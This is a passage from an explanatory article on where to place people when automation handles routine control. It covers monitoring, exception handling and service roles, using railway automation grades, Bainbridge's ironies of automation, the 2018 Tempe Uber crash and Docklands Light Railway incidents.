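# Where to put people when automation takes over routine control: monitoring, exception handling and service roles

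## Three places for a person when a machine does the routine work

In many transport, industrial and online systems, machines now handle routine control, the moment-to-moment decisions of normal operation, such as driving a train from one station to the next. The companies that run these systems still employ people alongside the machines, in quite different jobs. On the Central line of the London Underground, trains start and stop automatically while a driver sits in the cab, watches, and closes the doors. A remote agent for a robotaxi (self-driving taxi) company sits in an office and answers queries from the cars. An attendant on London's Docklands Light Railway rides a self-driving train and helps the passengers.

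For most of the journey, the Central line driver has a monitoring role, which means watching the automation work and stepping in on noticing a fault. The remote agent does exception handling, which means dealing with cases that the automation cannot or should not settle alone. An exception handler acts only when the machine, a rule or another person escalates a case, or passes it on. When helping passengers, the attendant has a service role, which means dealing with the people the automation affects. On a social media platform, those people include users who want someone to review a post the filter removed.

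The roles are easiest to tell apart by what starts the person's work. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes supervisors who watch live transcripts of chats between customers and AI agents, and who can move a chat to a human colleague. These supervisors are monitors because they use their own judgement to decide when to act, without a request from the system. An exception handler has nothing to do until a case arrives, and sees only the cases that arrive. Service work starts when somebody needs something, whether or not the machine has made an error.

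| Role | What starts the work | What the person sees | Time to act | What the person may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The person's own noticing | The whole process, nearly always normal | Until the fault does harm, sometimes seconds | The machine's behaviour: stop it, correct it, take over |
| Exception handling | A referred case | That case, with whatever context comes attached | As long as the system can safely wait | The outcome of that case |
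| Service | An affected person's need or request | The person and their account of the problem | Minutes for an ill passenger, perhaps days for an appeal | What happens to that person |

A person's role can change without a change in job title. The same chat supervisors also see flags on conversations where the customer's mood has worsened. A supervisor who opens only the flagged chats has become an exception handler, and nobody is monitoring the rest.

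### What the railway grades measure

Railways have the most settled vocabulary for how much a machine does. For trains with automatic protection against driving errors, the Grade of Automation (GoA) runs from 1 to 4. The table in *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), sorts the grades by who or what performs four tasks: setting the train in motion, stopping it, closing the doors, and running it during a disruption. At GoA1, a driver does all four. At GoA2, the machine starts and stops the train, while the driver closes the doors and handles disruptions. At GoA3, there is no driver, and an attendant on board does those last two tasks. At GoA4, all four are automatic and the train needs no staff aboard.

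Young's *Railway automation* (2019) gives the Central line as an example of GoA2 and the Docklands Light Railway as one of GoA3. The Riyadh Metro, with 176 km on six lines, is the longest GoA4 system in Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025). Automation is much easier on metros because their tracks are closed. On ordinary railways, which have level crossings and stray animals, GoA3 and GoA4 are still at the demonstration stage. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) describes trials with a converted railcar on about 20 km of Czech regional line.

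Young, an inspector at the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, sees the big step as the one from GoA1 to GoA2, where the person stops controlling the train and starts supervising the system that does. After that, the grades are a poor guide to what people do. Gurnik and colleagues describe the GoA3 attendant as someone on board for emergencies, door operation and help to travellers, a job that combines exception handling, a remaining piece of routine control and a service role. At GoA4 an operator can still put a host on the train to answer questions, and the grade stays the same because the train can run without one. The grades also don't cover people in the control room or on the platforms.

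### In, on and over the loop

Writers on AI more often describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop". The PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, gives the common definitions in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts on it, as when a doctor considers an AI system's suggested diagnoses before making the final diagnosis. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens.

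The PDPC treats "on the loop" as another name for "over the loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use "on the loop" for a person who watches and intervenes on exceptions, and "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. The distinction is worth keeping because someone who reviews a monthly error rate sees mistakes too late to stop them.

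Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test. They ask whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a "gate", and so in the loop. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is a "switch", and so on the loop. They contrast a computer that acts once a human approves with one that allows the human a limited time to veto. The two screens might look nearly identical, but if the person is away, the approval system stops while the veto system carries on.

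This is a good test of how a decision depends on a person, but it reveals very little about what the person does all day. Within the same minute, the GoA2 driver is a gate for the doors, which stay open until the driver closes them, and a switch for the driving. A remote agent is a gate when the car waits for the answer. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every proposal a system makes is also a gate, but Baum and Laux point out that a clerk who does so without real judgement is in the loop and oversees nothing. The attendant looking after a sick passenger is neither gate nor switch, and the vocabulary has no word for that job.

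The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it comes from three separate fields, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the system. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recommend that people describing deployed decision systems stop relying on the phrase and instead state who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect. A job description has to cover the same four points.

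### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against leaving a person to monitor the machine. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. This removes the easy work and leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Broadly, the operators must now monitor whether the automation is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

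People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a fully attentive operator could not check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer is there to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have to do so with the same human judgement that the designer considered inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

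Taking over from the automation goes badly because the operator is out of practice. A skilled operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when they have to take control. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use.

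The operator also doesn't know what the process is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this. The alarm also usually means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has less.

Automation's damage to operators' skills can take a generation to show. Bainbridge noted a worry that automated plants relied on operators who had learned by controlling the process by hand, and that later recruits would not have their skills. The systems that least often need intervention may therefore need the most spending on training.

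Bainbridge built the argument from other people's findings rather than a new experiment, and it has held up well. In a 2017 retrospective that borrows the title *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch reviewed later accidents and judged the problems still unresolved. Strauch also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. Mitchell and colleagues now extend the argument to people who supervise AI agents, though they describe the evidence there as still emerging.

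Operators lose practice when interventions are rare. Bainbridge accepted in the original paper that an operator who deals with frequent alarms through the day gets plenty of experience as part of normal work. For staffing, this is an important point in favour of exception handling, because a person who takes referred cases from many machines gets far more practice than one who watches a single very good machine. But the exception handler still starts each case without knowing the current state of the process.

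### Waiting safely and failing loudly

Having a person take over a case without having followed it is acceptable only if the system can wait. A safe waiting state is one in which the system can stay without harm until a person responds, such as a vehicle parked off the road. Bainbridge made the same distinction without using the term. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down and leave the person to work out what happened. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to keep it stable. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

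The waiting state has to last longer than the time until someone is free, plus the time that person needs to understand the case, plus the time for the answer to take effect. Suppose an agent takes 30 seconds to pick up a request and 60 to understand it, and the vehicle takes another 10 to act on the reply. A car parked off the road can easily wait those 100 seconds, but a car stopped in a fast lane may not be able to. The waiting state can also be unsafe for some of the people in it. A train stopped in a tunnel may be in no danger of a collision but still be a bad place for a passenger with chest pains.

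A safe waiting state is also useless if the machine never enters it. A silent failure is an error that the machine does not recognise or report, so it is never escalated. Bainbridge described how automatic control can produce one. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller that keeps the level constant will open the inlet valve further as the leak grows, and the gauge reading will stay normal. The level drops only once the valve is fully open, when the controller can no longer compensate. Checking the valve as well as the level would reveal the leak early. Bainbridge's general rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Gradual decline makes a machine's fault harder to notice, although it may be a virtue in a person under stress.

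A hazard can also go unreported because the system does not cover it. Young describes a case at Llanbadarn in Wales, where in June 2011 a train ran on to a level crossing with the barriers raised. The signalling system that fed the cab display was not connected to the crossing. A separate signal showed that the crossing was open to the road, but the driver was concentrating on the display and did not notice the signal.

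Having more or better exception handlers does not help catch silent failures, because those cases never reach them. A monitor who happens to be looking, a reviewer who checks past decisions, or the person affected has to catch them instead. The service role is therefore also useful for detecting failures, since a passenger's report of a burning smell or a user's dispute over a removal may be the first sign that the machine has gone wrong.

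### Most systems mix the roles

Few real systems rely on a single role because of the weaknesses described above. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight spread over several people. An operator may watch individual outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. The paper also distinguishes handover, where a person takes over because the machine has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, where a person has to spot the bad output and decide whether to override it. Handover can work as exception handling if the machine recognises its limit and can wait, but error detection cannot depend on the machine requesting help.

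The roles can be mixed across a team or within a single post, and the single post is riskier. Baum and Laux warn that someone who both runs a process and oversees it may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. One person also cannot be in two places at once. The GoA3 attendant may have a jammed door at one end of the train and a frightened child at the other. Splitting the work among several people avoids that conflict but adds handoffs, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that layered arrangements typically fail because escalation paths are unclear. Designers therefore have to decide how to divide a limited number of people among the three roles, and which duty comes first when one person holds two roles and is needed in both at once.

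## Decide whether anyone should keep watching the routine

A person watching a machine can prevent harm only if the fault shows in something they can see, they have enough time to respond, and they are paying attention when it appears, whether that is in the fifth minute of a shift or the fifth hour.

The condition about time is easy to write down:

time from first visible sign to last useful action > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

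This calculation resembles the one for a safe waiting state, but the time is counted from a different point. An exception handler's time starts with a request, which comes with a sound or a case on a screen, while the time for a person monitoring starts when the fault becomes visible, whether or not they are looking.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

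The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looked down towards the bottom of the console, where her phone was |
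| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would carry on along the next lane | Looking down, as the car came out of a curve and the pedestrian came into normal view |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered an emergency and held back the brakes for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
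| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph under maximum braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver had 1.9 seconds to start braking after the car came out of the curve. That figure looks cautious, because it seems to come from subtracting the braking time from the time to impact, and a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. The car would have stopped in about 70 feet. With 243 feet to go, a driver could have travelled for about 2.7 seconds, or 170 feet, before braking.

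The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer just before it, so she took about a second to respond. This is only one measurement, from a startled person who steered rather than braked, but it suggests that an alert person would have had enough time to respond, with roughly a second to spare on the NTSB's figure.

One badly timed glance down would use up a one-second margin. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

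The condition about visibility was only partly met, because the operator could have seen the pedestrian but not the fault in the software. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was crossing. The tablet beside the wheel displayed the route and the car's movement, but nothing that revealed this fault. Uber also expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. An operator who saw the pedestrian might reasonably have waited to see whether the car would brake by itself, which would have used up some of the same two seconds.

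The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. The problem went beyond this operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors seldom checked the videos. The company had also stopped putting a second person in the car about five months before the crash.

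An exception handler could not have saved the pedestrian either. The system registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a person to respond and the car to stop. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber switched it off during self-driving, partly because its radar and Uber's were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for this kind of fault.

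### How attention holds up

The classic experiment on sustained attention is Norman Mackworth's clock test, from the 1940s. Observers watched a pointer move in equal steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported whenever it made a double step. They missed roughly one in six double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. This decline is one reason for Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

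The operator in the Tempe crash may have looked away from the road because almost nothing ever went wrong. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Time on task does not explain her lapse very well, because her longest glance away from the road, which lasted 26.5 seconds, came only about a quarter of an hour into the drive.

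People are bad at finding things that are rarely there. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40% or more for untrained people in some experiments where at most one display in ten had a target.

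Experts have the same problem in real jobs. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened are likely to have breast cancer (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The cases were identical, but the settings differed in more than the share of cancers, since the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study.

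The effect is even stronger for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

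All these people judged one image at a time, whereas someone monitoring a routine usually watches a display that keeps changing. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, which is closer to that job, people searched continuously for two kinds of target. They missed the rarer kind more often and took longer to respond when they found it.

Researchers still dispute why people miss rare targets. The usual explanations are that people give up the search sooner or become less willing to report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether people miss them because they are thinking about something else. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, a question on the screen asked whether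 the person had just been thinking about the task. The group with rare targets missed more of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

I would not lean on that result too heavily.

The experimenters did not control whose mind wandered, so boredom or tiredness could have caused both the wandering and the misses. Dewis and colleagues also expect rarity to have some direct effect. But if mind wandering causes even some of the misses, checking that the person monitoring is looking at the screen is not enough.

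A related problem is automation complacency, which means poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is lower in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures when the machine seldom fails. Drivers of semi-automatic trains may have a similar problem. *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines* (Hunter and McDermid, 2022) links monotonous work to momentary sleep and to door incidents on the London Underground.

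A more reliable machine can be safer overall even if its monitor becomes complacent. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors a year and its monitor misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. Engineers then cut the errors to 20, and the monitor, who now sees fewer, misses 40%, so 8 get through. But the monitor now catches only 12 errors a year instead of 90, for the same salary.

### Why referral can help

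People are more likely to miss problems when problems are rare, which is also the best argument for exception handling. Someone monitoring the routine sees almost only normal cases. If a filter picks out the suspicious ones, the person who handles them sees a much higher share of real problems and should miss fewer.

The mammography figures give a rough idea of the gain. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, of which 40 are real faults. A monitor who looks at every case and misses 30% of the faults catches 28. Now suppose a filter refers 80 cases to a reviewer, including 36 of the 40 faults. If the reviewer misses 12% of those 36 faults, they catch about 32 while looking at 80 cases instead of 10,000.

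The filter's misses matter just as much. If it refers only 30 of the 40 faults, the reviewer catches about 26, which is fewer than the monitor did. On these figures, the filter has to refer about 80% of the real faults before the reviewer catches more than the monitor. An organisation that doesn't know what share its filter refers cannot tell which arrangement is better.

When a higher share of the items in a queue are real problems, reviewers may come to expect problems and report more that aren't there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people make fewer correct detections but also fewer false alarms. Extra false alarms are tolerable if each one only leads to a second look, but less so if it stops a train.

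The benefit disappears if the queue fills with trivial cases. Adding 9,000 routine cases to the 80 in the example would bring the share of real faults back to about 0.4%, where it started. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva in which people first picked the item in each display that looked most like the target, then decided whether it was one. The first step worked well in earlier research, but at the second step people went back to missing rare targets. Every display had produced a candidate, so most candidates were still false. Something similar may cause the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which users of AI agents stop paying close attention to the requests they approve.

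### The case for keeping watchers

The strongest reason to keep a person monitoring the routine is that they have a separate source of information, so they can catch faults that the system can't detect and therefore won't refer to them. In the Tempe crash, the system did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, but a person looking through the windscreen could have seen the pedestrian well before that.

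A person monitoring for a list of known faults may miss an unfamiliar one, as most radiologists did in an experiment that Wolfe describes. Researchers placed a picture of a gorilla in a set of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of lung cancer. Only 4 reported the gorilla. The radiologists were competent, but they were concentrating on small, round, white spots, and the gorilla was large and black.

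Noticing 4 out of 24 failures can still be useful. A machine that handles thousands of similar cases may repeat a silent failure many times, and a monitor needs to notice it only once for engineers to start looking for the cause. If each occurrence has an independent one-in-six chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of ten is about 84%. That helps with an error that wrongly delays parcels, but not with one that kills someone the first time it occurs.

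Keeping people on watch is easier to justify in control rooms than in test cars. Suppose each train on a network has a problem once in 100 days. A person watching one train sees three or four problems a year, while control room staff watching 100 trains see about one a day. The staff get more practice and have less reason to assume that nothing will happen. They can also see patterns that someone handling single cases would miss, such as the same door fault on several trains. If the trains can stop safely, the staff often have minutes to respond rather than seconds.

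This argument is based more on arithmetic than on trials. The search experiments mostly tested individuals at a screen, not teams with radios and other work to do. Someone watching 100 trains also looks at each one less, so a control room is a poor place to catch a fault that shows on one camera for three seconds.

Adding a second person does not automatically solve the problem of attention. If two people each missed 30% of faults independently, both would miss only 9% of them. But a fault that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the other, and each may rely on the other to look. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on having two people search the same images inconclusive. One study found that it reduced the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, and another found that it did not. The NTSB nevertheless thought that removing Uber's second operator had made testing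 riskier. The second person could have spotted the hazard and served as a reminder to the first to do the job.

### Remedies for failing attention

One remedy is to shorten the watch, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. It had let operators drive for up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2. Even 2 hours is far longer than Mackworth's half-hour, and the new limits would not have made a difference in Tempe, where the car had been on public roads for only 39 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, but they did not test this.

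Rotation also means that each new monitor has to get to know the state of the process. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, so a monitor on a half-hour spell could spend most of that time catching up. Overlapping the spells would let the person leaving brief the person arriving, but it would take more staff.

Uber also brought back the second person and installed a camera that watches the person in the driver's seat. If that person looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. This would probably have exposed the phone use long before the crash, but it cannot detect when someone looking at the road is thinking about something else.

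Planted test cases make targets less rare for the person watching. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Airports use the system mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to take remedial training.

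Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary targets they found. A later experiment used two targets and tracked the eye movements of 32 people. The share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

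The gain did not carry over to targets that the experimenters never planted. In one version of the experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, but the planted displays contained only one of the two. They got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking may explain this result: with planted cases, people inspected about as many items as before, but looked first at those resembling the target they had seen most often. Planted cases therefore help people find known faults, but may not help them find the unfamiliar silent failures that are the main reason to keep a monitor.

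Other findings are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen the images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

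Even so, planted cases are useful for measuring how well monitoring works. Wolfe points out that a patient whose cancer a radiologist misses may never return to the clinic, so nobody learns of the error. Most monitoring posts have the same problem. If a manager plants 50 faults over a few months and the monitor catches 20, the manager at least knows that the monitor catches less than half of such faults. Planting is easy with X-rays, recorded video or chat transcripts. Putting a pedestrian in front of a moving car on a public road would be too dangerous, so those tests have to take place in a simulator or on a closed track.

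Giving the monitor more time may be easier than improving the monitor's attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car can stop in about 23 feet with the same braking. From the point where the Tempe pedestrian came into normal view, the driver would have about 6 seconds to start braking, compared with 2.7 at 44 mph, so a three-second glance at a phone would still leave time to stop.

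### When a monitoring post is worth keeping

A monitoring post is worth keeping if the monitor can see signs of trouble that don't come from the machine's own judgement, and has enough time to respond even after an ordinary lapse in attention. A manager should work out how much time is needed from the response times of people who aren't expecting a fault. If an alert person needs 1 second to respond and people commonly look away for 3, the system has to allow at least 4 seconds.

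The organisation also needs to measure what share of problems the monitor catches, either by planting test cases or by later checking what the monitor let through. Otherwise it is paying for monitoring without knowing whether it works. The monitor needs the authority to stop the process and a reason to stay engaged, such as a steady flow of real events across a network.

Where harm arrives faster than that, automatic protection has to come first. A monitor may still be worth adding while the machine is new, because tests are meant to find unknown faults. The organisation should then keep speeds low, assign two people to monitor the machine and check that they are paying attention. It should not rely on them to catch a fault in the last two seconds.

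If a monitoring post fails these tests, removing it frees people for exception handling or service work, but someone still has to look for failures that trigger no alarm. They can review a random sample of the cases the machine treated as normal, or compare its output with an independent measurement. People can do these checks at a desk, at a pace that suits human attention, if the harm develops slowly enough for a later check to catch the failure in time.

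## Place staff with the people served: attendants on driverless trains

A railway that no longer wants staff to monitor a self-driving train from the cab can move them to work among the passengers. First it has to find out what else they did in the cab, because a driver's job includes duties that aren't on any task list, and these may go undone once the driver leaves.

### What drivers do besides driving

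Helsinki planned to make its metro driverless in 2014, with staff monitoring the trains from a control room. Hannu Karvonen of VTT, Finland's technical research centre, and colleagues studied the drivers' work before the change and reported the results in *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011). They used core-task analysis, which starts from what the work must achieve and what makes that difficult, rather than from the official task list. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), an earlier paper on the same research, describes interviews with 12 people and field observation of 4, followed by a workshop on the findings.

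Besides moving the train and working the doors, the drivers watched what was happening around the train, worked out what it meant and reacted, often before anything had gone wrong. They also passed information between people in the metro system who depended on each other for it. For example, a driver who sees a platform filling up can tell the control room before the crowd becomes dangerous. Karvonen and colleagues warned that automating the driving without accounting for these duties could worsen the service and lead to safety problems.

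The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction from a small study, and the metro organisation chose the participants. It is also untested in Helsinki, where the city's operator still recruits people to drive metro trains, according to Metropolitan Area Transport Ltd's *Become a driver*.

Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, has produced a much longer inventory. Its *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers the work of the driver and the train host on a passenger train in northern Sweden. The driver brakes earlier when crushed leaves make the rails slippery, and climbs down to clear snow and ice. The driver may also recognise a cracked rail from a strong jolt, and can detect a fault in the overhead line from sparks. The host gives first aid, fights small fires, works the wheelchair lift, keeps luggage away from the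 exits and leads an evacuation.

Some of these duties protect against failures that the automatic system doesn't report. Trains with no sensor for cracked rails will keep running over a crack without reporting it. The host may also notice jerky starts or trains that stop slightly out of place, which could be the first sign of a fault in the automatic driving.

### Sorting the duties

Who should take over a duty depends largely on whether it needs someone on the spot and how long it can wait. The table shows one way to sort the duties on an urban line.

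| Duty | Who can take it | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, braking, stopping in the right place | Machine | This is routine control |
| Replanning trains after a delay | Control room | It takes a view of the whole line |
| Checking that the doors have caught nobody | Attendant or platform staff; a machine if its sensors are good enough | The train must not leave before the check |
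| First aid, fire, disorder | Attendant; station staff if trains reach a station quickly | Someone has to be there within minutes |
| Directions, ticket problems, wheelchair access | Station staff or attendant | Most requests come at stations |
| Moving a train after a fault | Attendant trained to drive, or a remote operator | A remote operator needs a working video link |
| Leading passengers out between stations | Attendant | Other staff may take a long time to arrive |
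| Noticing odd jolts, smells and noises | Sensors for known faults; attendant and passengers for the rest | Nobody can list every fault in advance |

Giving the control room every task that nobody has to do on the spot may add to controllers' workload. Dressler and colleagues put Dutch drivers and controllers through simulated delays and disruptions, first with manual trains and then with GoA2 trains. In the delay, traffic controllers' average rating of their workload rose from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the average for network controllers, who replan trains over a wider area, rose from 2.2 to 3.3. The ratings rose even though the controllers had already handled the same delay that morning and found it easier the second time. Part of the cause was software and procedures that did not fit automatic trains, so a better design might remove some of the extra work. In the larger disruption,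 the difference could have been due to chance.

Drawing on an analysis of tasks and earlier research, the same study predicts that GoA2 will leave drivers bored, short of practice and with too little to do. Drivers who took part in the simulation named the same risks afterwards. However, their workload ratings hardly changed, going from 3.3 to 3.0 in the delay and from 3.0 to 3.2 in the disruption. Each figure is based on three to six drivers. The ratings are weak evidence against underload, because a disruption session lasted only about half an hour and boredom takes longer to set in.

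A driver with too little to do in the cab could do useful work in the carriages instead. A railway in London has operated this way since the 1980s.

### The Docklands attendant

The Docklands Light Railway opened on 31 August 1987 with a "train captain" on each train, according to the *Docklands Light Railway (DLR)* page on Fandom, a fan-written encyclopedia. The railway now calls them passenger service agents. They patrol the train, check tickets, make announcements, help passengers and close the doors. KeolisAmey Docklands, which operates the railway, puts an agent on every train, so more than 50 are on board at the busiest times. Passengers make about 379,000 journeys on the network each weekday.

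This role avoids many of the problems of a pure monitoring post. The agent has work to do between stations even when the train is running normally, and practises the door procedure at every stop. But the agent may need to drive only when something has failed, and so may get little practice at it.

The trains have three modes, which the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes in *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010):

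- In automatic mode, a computer on the train exchanges messages constantly with a central computer, and staff in a control centre monitor the network. If the messages stop, so does the train, and it stays put until it receives authorisation to continue.
- In manual mode with automatic protection, the agent drives from a desk at the front. The emergency brakes come on if the agent goes too fast or sets off before the system has set a route.
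- Emergency shunt mode is for a complete failure of the signalling. The agent drives at up to 20 km/h with only limited automatic protection, and may use this mode only when the controller gives the instruction and authorises the movement.

The agent therefore has the most responsibility in emergency shunt mode, which has the least protection, and a train running in that mode derailed in March 2009. But a trained person aboard can save a lot of time. The network has 45 stations on 40 km of track, so stations are roughly 900 metres apart, and a train that stops halfway between two of them is about 450 metres from a platform. At 20 km/h, an agent could drive it there in less than a minute and a half once the controller had given permission.

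### The train that left its agent behind

At about 09:45 on 30 October 2007, a Docklands train left West India Quay with passengers on board but no agent. The Register's *Docklands train runs off without operator* (2007) gives the simplest explanation, which is that the agent pressed the button to close the doors while standing on the platform, and the train then left without her.

The train ran normally to the next station, Westferry, where it stopped and passengers could get off. Another agent met it there, and it carried on to Bank. The railway told Londonist (2007), a local news site, that passengers had been safe throughout and that its control centre could take control of any train.

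That is a fair defence of the driving, but a weaker one of the service passengers were supposed to get. The train had in effect run as a GoA4 train for one stop, and the automatic system did not need the agent to keep it away from other trains. However, a controller could have stopped the train but could not have helped someone who collapsed on it. If the signalling had failed between the stations, nobody aboard could have driven the train to a platform.

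The door button was designed only to close the doors, but everyone assumed that whoever pressed it was on the train. A railway that relies on having an attendant aboard needs to check for one, perhaps by requiring a second button press inside the train after the doors have closed. That would add a second or two to every stop.

### The coat in the door at Bank

A more serious failure happened at Bank, an underground terminus, on the evening of 6 February 2017. RAIB's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station on the Docklands Light Railway* (2017) gives its timing to the second.

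The agent started to close the doors at 21:29:48. Someone boarded late and blocked the leading door, which partly opened and then began to close again by itself. Another passenger had just come on to the platform. She walked up to that door and stopped when she saw it closing, but at 21:29:53 it caught the drawstring of her open coat. She pulled at the cord, could not free it, and got her left arm out of its sleeve. Four seconds after the door caught the cord, the train left, pulling the coat off her other arm and into the tunnel. She was distressed but unhurt.

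The door system had failed silently. Its specification required it to detect a block 30 mm wide and 60 mm deep. In RAIB's tests, it did much better than that with rigid objects and could detect the edge of a steel ruler. But cord and cloth bent around the rubber strips on the door edges, and the system treated the door as closed.

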